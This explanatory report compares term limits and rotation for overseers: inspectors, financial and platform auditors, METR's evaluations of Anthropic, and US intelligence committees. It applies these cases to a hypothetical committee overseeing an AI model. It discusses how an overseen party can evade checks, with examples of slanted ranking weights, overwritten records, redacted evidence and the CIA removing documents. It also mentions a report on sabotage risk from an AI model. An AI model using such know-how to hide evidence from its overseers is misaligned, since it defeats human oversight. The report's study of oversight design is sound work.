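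### New inspectors in Florida restaurants

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied real restaurant inspections in Florida. After accounting for differences between inspectors, they found that new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had reported on a second visit.

Without that adjustment, the comparison would mix two effects of sending a new inspector. Inspectors differ in how strict they are and what they look for. One may care most about refrigerator temperatures and another about pests, so a new inspector can find different problems even if both are equally attentive. Jin and Lee attribute the difference that remains after the adjustment to attention, which appears to be higher on an inspector's first visit than on later ones. Their simulations suggest that both training and rotation affect what inspectors report.

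More recorded violations do not necessarily mean safer food, because a new inspector might also record trivial faults that an experienced one would rightly ignore. But a repeat inspector who has stopped noticing faults will not record them, even if nobody has offered a favour or made a threat.

### Fresh eyes and weaker ties

Rotation can help because newcomers notice more or because they have weaker ties to the people they inspect. Abbink's experiment isolates the effect of ties. The officials in it had nothing to inspect and knew exactly what each choice would do, so noticing more could not have helped them. Rotation changed their behavior because it kept them from building a relationship with one firm.

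The restaurant study points more toward fresh eyes than toward ties. Inspectors were already paying less attention by their second visit, when they had had little time to form a close relationship. The study can't rule out ties, because an inspector may feel awkward about criticising someone even after a single meeting. Still, boredom or the assumption that little has changed would explain such an early drop more easily than friendship or a bargain.

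An organisation can get a newcomer's view without ending anyone's term. If overseers on the cooperative's committee serve nine years and review the assistant every quarter, only one of each person's 36 reviews is a first look. Bringing in a different outside reviewer each year would provide nine first looks over the same period. The committee's overseers could stay long enough to understand the system, while the visitors reported what seemed odd to them.

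Such visits would do much less to weaken ties between overseers and engineers. A long-serving overseer who had grown close to the engineers could dismiss the visitor's concerns as mistakes by someone who didn't understand the assistant. To break those ties, the cooperative would have to move the overseer or give the decision to someone else. It could also assign reviews at random shortly beforehand, so that no engineer would know which overseer to win over. With nine overseers, an engineer who had won over one would have only a one-in-nine chance of getting that person for any particular review.

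How often to rotate people also depends on how much they need to know for the task. A newcomer could learn to compare a summary of the merger with the original proposal in a few hours. Tracing a slant through the assistant's sources, ranking weights and training data, like inspecting a reactor, could take months or years to learn. The cooperative could therefore rotate summary checkers every few months but let the analysts who investigate the system stay for several years.

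## Auditors of companies, online platforms and AI developers

Most companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have no say in which inspectors the NRC sends. Many countries limit how long an auditor can work for one company, partly to make auditors less dependent on their clients. The European Union has set a similar limit for auditors of large online platforms. Some AI developers now let outside evaluators examine their internal records.

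An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, who cannot see its books. In Tirole's model, the investors would be the principal, the managers the agent and the auditor the supervisor. The agent in the model has to bribe the supervisor to keep quiet, but a company may only need to hire a different auditor the next year.

### Changing the partner or the whole firm

One partner at the audit firm leads each audit. Under partner rotation, a different partner must take over after a set number of years, but the firm keeps the client. Under firm rotation, the client must hire another firm. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, traces the American partner rule to 1978, when the limit was seven years. Congress cut it to five in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

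Since June 2016, the EU has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their lead audit partner after seven years and their audit firm after ten. A member state can let the same firm stay for up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it hires a second firm to audit alongside the first. A firm that wants a second decade must therefore win over the client as its first one ends, much like a judge seeking another term.

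Rotating the partner is cheaper than rotating the firm because the rest of the team still knows the client. But the European Commission doubted in 2010 that a new partner would criticise a colleague's earlier work. It also hoped that firm rotation would help smaller firms compete with the four that dominate the market. Opponents expected large companies to switch from one of the four to another.

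The United States considered firm rotation too. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, suggested that rotation was the best way to make auditors more sceptical of what managers told them. Most of the 684 comment letters that followed opposed the idea. Congress's audit office had already warned in 2003 that changing firms would cost money and that knowledge would be lost with each change. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The Senate did not pass it, but the board never formally proposed the rule. Audit firms would have lost long-standing clients under the rule, so their opposition is weak evidence about whether it would have improved audits.

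### The last year and the first

Researchers usually see only a company's finished accounts, so they can't tell what the auditor made the company correct. China provided a rare exception. From 2006, audit firms had to tell the finance ministry what each listed company's earnings had been before the audit. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used the difference between those figures and the published ones in a 2014 study of partner rotation. It covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*

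Audit partners in China generally had to leave a client after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that the partner running an audit was more likely to require a correction in the last year before a compulsory change, and that the new partner was more likely to require one in the first year afterwards. ACCA (2018), an accountants' professional body, reports that the study found no evidence of new partners reversing the final-year corrections, as they might have done if they had merely disagreed with their predecessors.

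The new partner's corrections fit the idea of fresh eyes, as with the Florida restaurant inspectors. A different explanation fits the departing partner's corrections, since a colleague was about to take over the files and might find any errors. Brazilian mayors stole more in their last term, but nobody was certain to go through their accounts when they left. Expecting a well-informed successor can evidently make people more careful in their final year.

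Earlier corrections would be better still, since a partner who corrects the accounts in year five may have tolerated the same errors in years three and four. The cooperative could get some of the benefit sooner by having a second overseer repeat a randomly chosen review each quarter, using the same logs and summaries.

Some Chinese partners also get around the five-year limit. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (Chang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that many left voluntarily in their fourth year and came back a year later. These partners were less likely than others to qualify their approval of the accounts just before leaving and in the two years after returning, even though the quality of the accounts had fallen. The partners who filled in for them did no better than usual. A replacement who expects the old partner back in a year may have little reason to challenge the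 client.

American evidence is less favourable to partner rotation. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data from the US oversight board for 2008 to 2014. Their sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. They found no decline in audit quality, on average, as partners stayed longer, and little sign that new partners brought a useful fresh look.

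After a change of partner, audits took more hours but fees fell, so audit firms seem to have absorbed much of the cost of learning. Gipper and colleagues also found that future lead partners shadowed the current ones before taking over. Such shadowing, like the NRC's three-month overlap, may pass on the departing person's assumptions.

### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. Under the original rule, a company hired a firm for three years and could renew the contract twice before it had to change firms. An auditor therefore stood to lose six years of fees at the first renewal and three years of fees at the second, but had no further renewal at stake during its last three years.

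Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, asked whether auditors became stricter in that last period. A working version of the study by Cameran and colleagues covers 171 companies from 1985 to 2004, with 1,184 company-years in all. It measures strictness through working capital, which here means short-term assets other than cash, such as unpaid customer bills and stock, minus short-term liabilities other than debt. If this grows much faster than sales, the company may be counting income it will never receive. The abnormal part in year t is

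WC(t) − [WC(t − 1) ÷ S(t − 1)] × S(t)

where WC is working capital and S is sales. Suppose a company's sales rise from €100 million to €110 million while its working capital rises from €20 million to €25 million. The formula predicts €22 million, so €3 million is abnormal, or 2.7% of sales.

After accounting for company size, debt, growth and other factors, Cameran and colleagues found that the abnormal part was lower by an average of 1.2% of sales in the last three years than in the first three. Investors also seemed to trust reported profits more in the last three years. The paper quotes a remark from the US board's 2011 document that if Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had known in 1996 that a rival firm would come in in 1997, its relationship with Enron would have been very different.

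Experience could also explain the result, because an auditor in year eight knows the client better than one in year two. A simple comparison of averages counts somewhat against this, since it showed no significant difference between the first and second periods, when auditors should have been learning fastest. But cautious accounts aren't always accurate, and the sample left out companies that never reached a compulsory change, so it may have missed auditors who were strict early on and lost the client for it.

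Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, also studied Italy but reached the opposite conclusion. They found that accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a company changed audit firm than they were later. New auditors charged less at first, but their later fees rose by more than the initial discount. Disciplinary records also suggest that new auditors make more mistakes. Of the Italian partners suspended between 1992 and 2004, 58% were in the first three years with the client, a period that made up only 39% of the company-years in the working-capital study.

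Both Italian studies found that audits were better late in the nine years than early, but they give different explanations. If auditors improve because they learn about the company, each rotation loses that knowledge. If they improve because they can no longer be renewed, the remedy is to rule out renewal from the start. Italy did this in 2006 by replacing the three renewable contracts with a single nine-year appointment, the same length as a Strasbourg judge's term. Comparing auditors' first three years before and after 2006 would help to separate the explanations, because the change removed the renewals but left new auditors with just as much to learn.

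### What 128 studies add up to

Florio reviewed 128 studies of auditor rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 reached favourable conclusions, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. This near-even split is limited evidence about mandatory rotation, because 52 of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation took place in countries that had never required it. Many of those 52 compared long-serving auditors with newer ones, but auditors whose clients can keep them indefinitely have different incentives from auditors whose clients must eventually replace them.

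Some real experiments with firm rotation were too short to be useful. Spain repealed an early version of its rule before any company had to change auditors. South Korea required firm rotation only from 2006 to 2010. None of the studies in the review examined the EU after its 2016 reform.

*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) has since studied rotation using European auditors' published lists of the riskiest parts of each audit. The results favour changing the firm rather than the partner if the aim is a fresh look. A new partner inherits the firm's standard methods and usually joins a team that changes only gradually, and so has limited influence over what the audit covers. This suggests that replacing the cooperative's overseers one at a time may change its reviews little if they all use the same checklist.

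Rotation may also matter more where other checks are weak. Cameran and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which compulsory partner changes improved audits in regions with weak legal institutions. That could explain some of the difference between the Chinese and American results. AI oversight is closer to those regions because it has few established courts, standards or professional penalties to rely on.

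### Audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits include the systems that decide what people see. The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor must have relevant expertise, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year.

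Article 37 also bars an organisation that has audited the platform under this law for more than ten consecutive years. The first platforms came under these rules in 2023, so the limit will not force any of them to change auditors until the 2030s. The limit applies to the auditing organisation, with no separate limit for the person in charge. The word "consecutive" may also allow the Chinese partners' manoeuvre, because the article does not say how long an auditor must stay away before starting again.

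Even with the ban on fees that depend on the result, an auditor still has an interest in next year's contract. Under a ten-year limit with annual hiring, an auditor that loses the client over a critical report in its first year gives up as many as nine more years of fees, compared with only one in its ninth year. The auditor is therefore most dependent on the client at the beginning, when it also knows the client least.

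The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. The reports cover each of the law's duties, including two that concern recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks posts or videos. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations, and Article 38 requires at least one option that does not use a personal profile. Auditors also examine how the platform assessed wider risks from its systems, such as risks to elections.

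An accurate explanation of how a recommender works can still fail to reveal a slant. Suppose the cooperative's assistant, which ranks documents by relevance and by the authority of their source, told members that relevance counted for more. That would be true whether authority had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, but the staff letter comes first at 0.2 and the managers' report at 0.3. An auditor who checked only that the explanation was accurate would pass both versions.

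Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and an auditor who could not examine something must explain why in the report. This is a stronger right to evidence than most AI oversight bodies have, but it does not help with records that nobody kept, such as ranking weights that an engineer overwrote. An auditor also has to know that something exists before asking for it, a problem that Meta's Oversight Board had with the company's cross-check program. Platforms can remove confidential material from the public version of an audit, but they must send the full report to the European Commission with their reasons for each removal.

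### Paying the auditor from a common fund

The strongest evidence about who should choose and pay the auditor comes from an experiment on pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

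Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

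Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants in this group also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

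Every plant in the second group received random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not test a limit on how long an auditor could serve. Random assignment breaks up established partnerships, as in Abbink's bribery game, but it also prevents plants from choosing lenient auditors.

A term limit still lets managers choose their auditor. Suppose ten firms are qualified to audit the cooperative's assistant and two of them are lenient. The managers can hire one lenient firm for ten years, then the other, then the first again. With a lottery, the chance of getting a lenient firm is 20%. If no firm can serve twice in a row, the chance that the first two are both lenient is 2/10 × 1/9, or about 2%. The cooperative could have an outside body run the lottery and pay the fee from a fund that its managers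 do not control.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors who don't all depend on the same clients. Gujarat had enough to audit hundreds of plants. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they often work with several of the same developers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the outside evaluator whose estimates the UN panel used, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic invited METR to conduct the study while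 preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and according to the assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

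Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more generally that some information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so the company prefers to show it to evaluators who then publish reasoned conclusions. The concern about other developers is plausible, since a report on the dangers of faster AI progress should not explain how to achieve it. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion served.

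METR's arrangement gives the public a second opinion, but readers cannot check it themselves. This matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on auditors' private judgement about whether humans could lose control of AI. Financial auditors compare accounts with settled standards, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure this risk. On this view, companies should publish the evidence so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be.

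An earlier review involved much less secrecy. In March 2026, METR (2026) counted five deletions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR considered those labels appropriate. METR judged the deletions by their scope, the company's stated reasons, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any substantive disagreement.

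METR has also criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its existing models automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. It objected to a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

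These criticisms are evidence of independence, but METR still depends on the company in some ways. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for evaluations. According to Chan and Huamani, however, AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that studies advanced AI can hardly avoid some operational dependence on the few companies that make it.

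In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom have desks in the research centre where METR works. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical reviews suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but they cannot show what it would do if a harsher report put its access at risk.

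| Auditor or evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays it | What the audited company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company auditors | The company's audit committee | The company | Hire another firm |
| Platform auditors in the EU | The platform | The platform | Hire another firm; remove confidential material from the public report |
| Gujarat auditors in the experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Neither choose nor dismiss the auditor |
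| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with access and tokens from AI companies | End the access; remove non-public material from the published report |

### Rotating AI evaluators

Proposals for auditing AI developers have borrowed heavily from finance. To stop familiarity and self-interest from biasing audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on auditors selling other services to the developers they audit, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. Unlike partner and firm rotation, none of these measures limits how many years the same evaluator can study one developer.

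Changing METR's lead evaluator every few years would be equivalent to partner rotation. It would break some friendships, but the new leader would work in the same shared building and rely on the same access. Replacing METR would go further, if Anthropic could find a qualified successor. In October 2026 Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These organisations have different specialities, so they may not be able to replace one another. As long as Anthropic chooses the evaluators, it could also replace a strict one with a more lenient one and call the change rotation.

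A second evaluator could instead work alongside METR for part of each assessment, with the same access to the withheld evidence. Someone other than Anthropic would have to choose it. METR would then know that a qualified outsider would check its reading of the data, as a departing Chinese audit partner knew that a colleague would soon take over the files. The two evaluators could publish any disagreement about the conclusions without publishing the data.

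## The US congressional intelligence committees

One committee in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives oversee the CIA and the other US intelligence agencies. They can issue subpoenas and help set the agencies' budgets, whereas METR can study Anthropic only as long as the company allows it. The committees still rely on the agencies for most of their evidence, because nearly everything they review is secret. Both committees began with limits on how long a lawmaker could serve. The Senate abolished its limit in 2004, while the House kept one.

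### The limits of 1976 and 1977

Before 1976, subcommittees of the House and Senate armed services committees nominally oversaw the CIA. Many people thought these subcommittees were too close to the agency to be objective, according to *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report. After the press reported that intelligence agencies had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War, two temporary committees investigated and found further abuses. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

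The resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee (reproduced in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*) barred senators from serving on it for more than eight years in a row. From 1981, a third of the committee's members were also supposed to be new at the start of each two-year Congress, "to the greatest extent practicable".

The eight-year limit came from bargaining and the need to fit the congressional calendar. An early version of the resolution set the limit at six years, according to a U.S. Senate report from April 1976. The sponsors later compromised on nine. Staff then pointed out that a nine-year limit would force senators out halfway through a Congress, so Senator Charles Percy, who had preferred six, proposed eight. The Congressional Research Service reproduces the debate and Percy's summary of the plan, under which senators would rotate but the committee's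 staff would be "permanent with no rotation".

The Senate rule's eight-year limit did not fit well with replacing a third of the members at each new Congress. If every senator served the full eight years, a quarter of the seats would change hands each time. Replacing a third, or five of the original 15, implies an average stay of six years.

A representative can serve on the House intelligence committee in no more than four of any six consecutive Congresses, or eight years out of twelve. The Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on Intelligence* (2005) notes that the chair and the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side, are exempt. Party leaders fill the seats afresh for each Congress, as the office of Nancy Pelosi, then the incoming Speaker, explained in a statement in The Forward's *For Our Consideration*. A representative who wants the full eight years therefore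 has to be chosen four times, usually by the leader of their own party. The limit shortens service, but members still depend on reappointment, as Strasbourg judges did before 2010.

### Co-option and electoral convenience

Time's *A Watchdog at Last* reported in 1976 that the Senate limit was meant to prevent "cozy relationships between the watchers and the watched". The political scientist Amy Zegart doubts that this was the main reason. She pointed out in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that lawmakers on the armed services committees could also grow close to the people they oversee, but Congress has never limited their service.

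She argues that the limits suited lawmakers who wanted to be re-elected. Work on intelligence wins few votes because voters don't follow it closely, few interest groups care about it, and lawmakers can't tell constituents what they have done. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that nobody "gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. A limit lets every member soon move to an assignment that is more useful for re-election.

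This explanation has some weaknesses. Lawmakers who dislike a committee can usually ask to leave it, so they don't need a rule that also removes colleagues who want to stay. In the Senate, the new committee did not count towards the limit on how many committees a senator could join, so senators could serve on it without giving up another seat, though it still took up their time. Lawmakers also had a specific reason to distrust long-serving overseers of intelligence. During the 1976 debate, Senator Lowell Weicker called the record of the committees that had previously overseen the agencies "an unmitigated disaster".

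Zegart's account may better explain why the limits lasted. In the 1990s, several expert reports recommended abolishing them, including one in 1996 by the House committee's own staff. The limits were internal rules, so either chamber could have changed them without passing a law, but neither did until after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### How long overseers take to learn

Zegart reports that from 1975 to 2008, lawmakers with at least ten years' service made up a much smaller share of the intelligence committees than of two committees without term limits.

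| Share with ten or more years on the committee | Intelligence | Armed Services | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 15% | 30% | 31% |
| House | 5% | 32% | 23% |

An eight-year limit almost guarantees that few members will serve ten years, so the gap is weak evidence about the quality of oversight. The Senate figure is above zero partly because the limit covered only continuous service and partly because the data include a few years after the limit was repealed.

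According to Zegart, most representatives spent four years or less on the House committee, at most half the time the rule allowed. In the Congress that began in 1993, 11 of the committee's 19 representatives were new, although the limit alone would have required replacing only about five. The limit therefore cannot account for most of that turnover, some of which presumably came from election losses and retirements. NRC inspectors likewise often left their plants long before they had to.

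Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually "exhausts half" of a senator's eight years. He said this two days before the Senate voted on abolishing the limit, when a long estimate helped the case for repeal. But his estimate is plausible, because few lawmakers arrive with any relevant background. Zegart found that only two of the 535 lawmakers in the Congress of 2009–2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while typically at least a third of the members of the armed services committees had military experience. One committee employee told her that former soldiers "at least know the rank structure" and can start asking questions.

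If senators take four years to learn the work, then by the earlier experience formula, half of a committee's senators are experienced when everyone serves eight years. The share falls to a third if they serve six years, as the Senate's rule on new senators implied, and to zero if they leave after four, like most representatives.

Four years is also at least twice the learning time that the General Accounting Office estimated for nuclear inspectors. But inspectors work full-time at one plant, while senators divide their time among several committees, constituents and campaigning. The overseers on the cooperative's committee meet quarterly, so their situation is closer to the senators'. If they needed four years to learn the job, none would finish learning within a three-year term. Under staggered nine-year terms, five of the nine would be experienced, compared with seven if learning took two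 years.

Experience matters more when overseers have few other sources of advice. Inexperienced state legislators can turn to lobbyists, though this has drawbacks, but most outsiders lack access to the information they would need to advise the intelligence committees. Zegart doubts that even complete openness from the agencies would solve this problem, because what lawmakers learn from a briefing depends on whether they know what to ask.

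### Other reasons for weak oversight

Zegart interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, lawmakers and congressional staff, and nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. By her count, the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, compared with 77 by the Energy and Commerce Committee and 104 by the Foreign Affairs Committee. From 1985 to 2005 the Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, while the Senate Commerce Committee considered 241.

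These counts are a crude measure, as she acknowledges. They omit phone calls between staff and agencies and can't include operations that an agency abandoned because it expected awkward questions. An intelligence committee also covers a narrower field than a commerce committee. Even if the counts fairly measure effort, term limits are only one possible cause of the difference.

In 1976, Senator Robert Taft warned that the term limit and the Senate intelligence committee's low formal rank would lead able senators to avoid it. Zegart tracked the share of members who also held powerful posts elsewhere, such as party leader, chair of another committee or a seat on the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending. In the Senate, that share rose from 35% in 1977 to 73% in 1987, then fell to 47% in 1997 and 33% in 2007. The term limit was the same in 1987 and 1997, so it cannot explain the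 fall between those years by itself. The share then fell further after the Senate abolished the limit and raised the committee's rank. However, the committee had only 15 to 19 senators, so a few appointments could change the percentage a lot.

The committees also lacked staff. The Senate committee had 40 full-time staff in 1977 and 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59%. Congress's own auditors could have helped, but for more than forty years they could not audit the CIA. Lawmakers had to read secret documents in a secure room. One committee employee estimated that fewer than half of them ever did, and longer terms would not have helped those who didn't.

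Johnson and Wieder (2017), in *Spooks on the Hill*, found that at least a third of the two committees' professional staff, who guide the lawmakers, had previously worked for agencies the committees oversee. These people know which records exist and what to ask for, which is hard to learn elsewhere. They may also have friends and habits of thought from their old jobs, and the limits on lawmakers' service did not apply to them. If the cooperative's committee hired former engineers from the assistant's team as its analysts, it would face the same trade-off.

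Finally, the agencies could sometimes go around the committees. The intelligence committees approve programmes, but appropriations committees provide the money. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had twice voted to end a secret satellite programme, but the appropriations committees had kept funding it. An experienced intelligence committee could also have failed to end it. Similarly, engineers in the cooperative might get money from the board for a plan the oversight committee had rejected.

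### Repeal in the Senate

The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". Its 2004 report advised Congress to let lawmakers serve on the intelligence committees indefinitely so they could build expertise. The Senate agreed on 9 October 2004, by 79 votes to 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004). Four senators had reached the eight-year limit and would otherwise have had to leave the committee within months.

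The House kept its limit. In 2006, Pelosi's office explained this decision by pointing out that the commission had left the matter to Congress. It also said that party leaders considered many things when choosing people for the committee, including their other work. The statement defended the leaders' discretion more than rotation. In 2020, Just Security's *For House, Senate National Security Committees, Stopgaps for Term Limits* again urged the House to abolish its limit, citing research in which representatives became more effective at passing laws as they gained experience. However, passing a law requires allies and knowledge of procedure, and someone can be good at it without being able to tell when an agency is hiding something.

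### The two committees since 2004

Only one of the two committees has a term limit, but comparing them cannot easily show the limit's effect because the Senate changed much more than the limit in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary* (2004), the same resolution abolished the rule on new senators, changed how party leaders made appointments and set up a subcommittee for oversight. It also let each senator on the committee choose one of its employees as a personal representative. The table shows the main differences between the committees, with party numbers from CNAS's *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019), a think-tank paper.

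| Feature | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on service | None since January 2005 | Four Congresses in any six, except for the chair and ranking member |
| Majority and minority seats in 2019 | 8 and 7 | 13 and 9 |
| Minority party's leader on the committee | Vice chair, who can stand in for the chair | Ranking member, who cannot |
| Personal representative on the committee's staff | One for each senator | None |

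CNAS recommends that the House copy the Senate's vice chair and narrow majority, because it considers bipartisan cooperation important to good oversight. If the Senate committee works better, either of those features could be the reason. CNAS also doubts that larger structural changes would fix what critics dislike. The R Street Institute's *Strengthening Congressional Oversight of the Intelligence Community* (2016) noted that nobody had systematically evaluated whether earlier reforms had worked. No good comparison of the two committees has yet isolated the effect of term limits.

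The government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records allows a rough comparison of the two committees, only one of which had a term limit. The programme continued for years under both. CNAS reports that officials repeatedly briefed both committees on it and that judges approved it, but the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Members of both committees were bound by secrecy, and some may have considered the programme justified, so the episode cannot show that tenure makes no difference. It does show that the public may learn little from overseers who have received the evidence.

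The government wrote a letter to inform Congress about the phone records, but the House committee's leaders did not pass it on to other representatives in the months before an important vote on the programme, according to a Washington Post report that R Street cites. They held a briefing instead, which some representatives considered inadequate. In this case the overseers themselves controlled what information reached the people they served. The House term limit could not have removed the chair and ranking member, the committee's two most senior figures, because they are exempt.

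Both committees have a formal procedure for publishing secrets against the president's wishes. Under the Senate committee's founding resolution, the committee votes to release the information and the president has five days to object. If the president objects, the committee can send the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session. R Street found that by 2016 nobody had ever completed the equivalent House procedure. A right to publish may likewise be of little use to the cooperative's overseers if they first need approval from the managers whose conduct they want to reveal.

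### Mike Turner's seat

In January 2025 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, decided not to reappoint Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, as chair of the House committee. Turner had joined the committee in 2015 and had been its senior Republican since the start of 2022. He had passed the eight-year limit, and without the chair's exemption he lost his seat as well, according to The Washington Times (2025), which cited an inside source. The committee had several empty Republican seats, so he was not kept off for lack of room.

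The exemption had let Turner serve for ten years, which kept an experienced person in charge but also made him more dependent on the Speaker. A chair who loses the post within the first eight years can stay on the committee, continue to read secret material and question the successor's decisions. A chair who loses it after eight years also loses access to that material. The eight-year limit was meant to protect the committee's independence from the agencies, but in this case it also gave more power to the Speaker, who made the appointments.

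A chair in Turner's position could easily foresee the risk of being removed, though Turner's removal does not show that he had changed his conduct to please Johnson, or that Johnson wanted the committee to see less. The cooperative could avoid this problem by applying a nine-year limit to its committee's chair as well as the other members, and letting the overseers elect the chair from among themselves.

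### Documents on the CIA's computers

In March 2009 the Senate committee opened an inquiry into how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the resulting dispute in a speech to the Senate on 11 March 2014. The CIA would not send its records to the committee's offices, so the committee's staff read them in a building the agency had leased in Virginia, on computers the agency provided. Contractors for the CIA reviewed each document before the staff could see it. The collection grew to more than six million pages.

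In May 2010 the staff noticed that some documents they could previously open were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages that February and roughly another 50 in mid-May. According to Feinstein, the agency first denied this, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised to the committee.

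The staff later found drafts of an internal CIA review that, Feinstein said, agreed with some of the committee's most critical findings. Because documents had disappeared before, they took a printed copy of part of the review to a safe in the Senate. The CIA believed they were not entitled to it. In January 2014 the agency told Feinstein that it had searched the committee's computers in the Virginia building. That July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network, and the director, John Brennan, apologised.

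Because the CIA controlled the computers, it could remove evidence even after the overseers had received it. The staff discovered the removals because they had worked with the collection long enough to know what it had contained. An employee who arrived in June 2010 would have seen up to six million pages and had no reason to think that 920 items were missing. Rotating the staff that spring could therefore have hidden the removals, even if it had prevented friendships with CIA officers.

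The committee could have depended less on memory by keeping its own copies of everything it received. If secrecy ruled that out, it could have kept a list of the files with a digital fingerprint of each, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for AI models. A newcomer could then have compared the list with the files on the computers and found any that were missing or altered. The cooperative's committee could do this with the assistant's logs and old prompts, although a list would not reveal records the engineers never handed over.

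The inquiry also depended on how long senators could serve on the committee. Feinstein had joined in 2001, so under the old eight-year limit she would have had to leave in January 2009, two months before the inquiry began.

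## US state legislatures under term limits

In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long state legislators could serve. Many supporters hoped to break up close relationships between legislators and lobbyists. Well-connected lobbyists seem to have lost some of their advantage. But in Michigan, which had the strictest limits, legislators came to rely more on lobbyists for information and paid less attention to the state agencies they oversaw.

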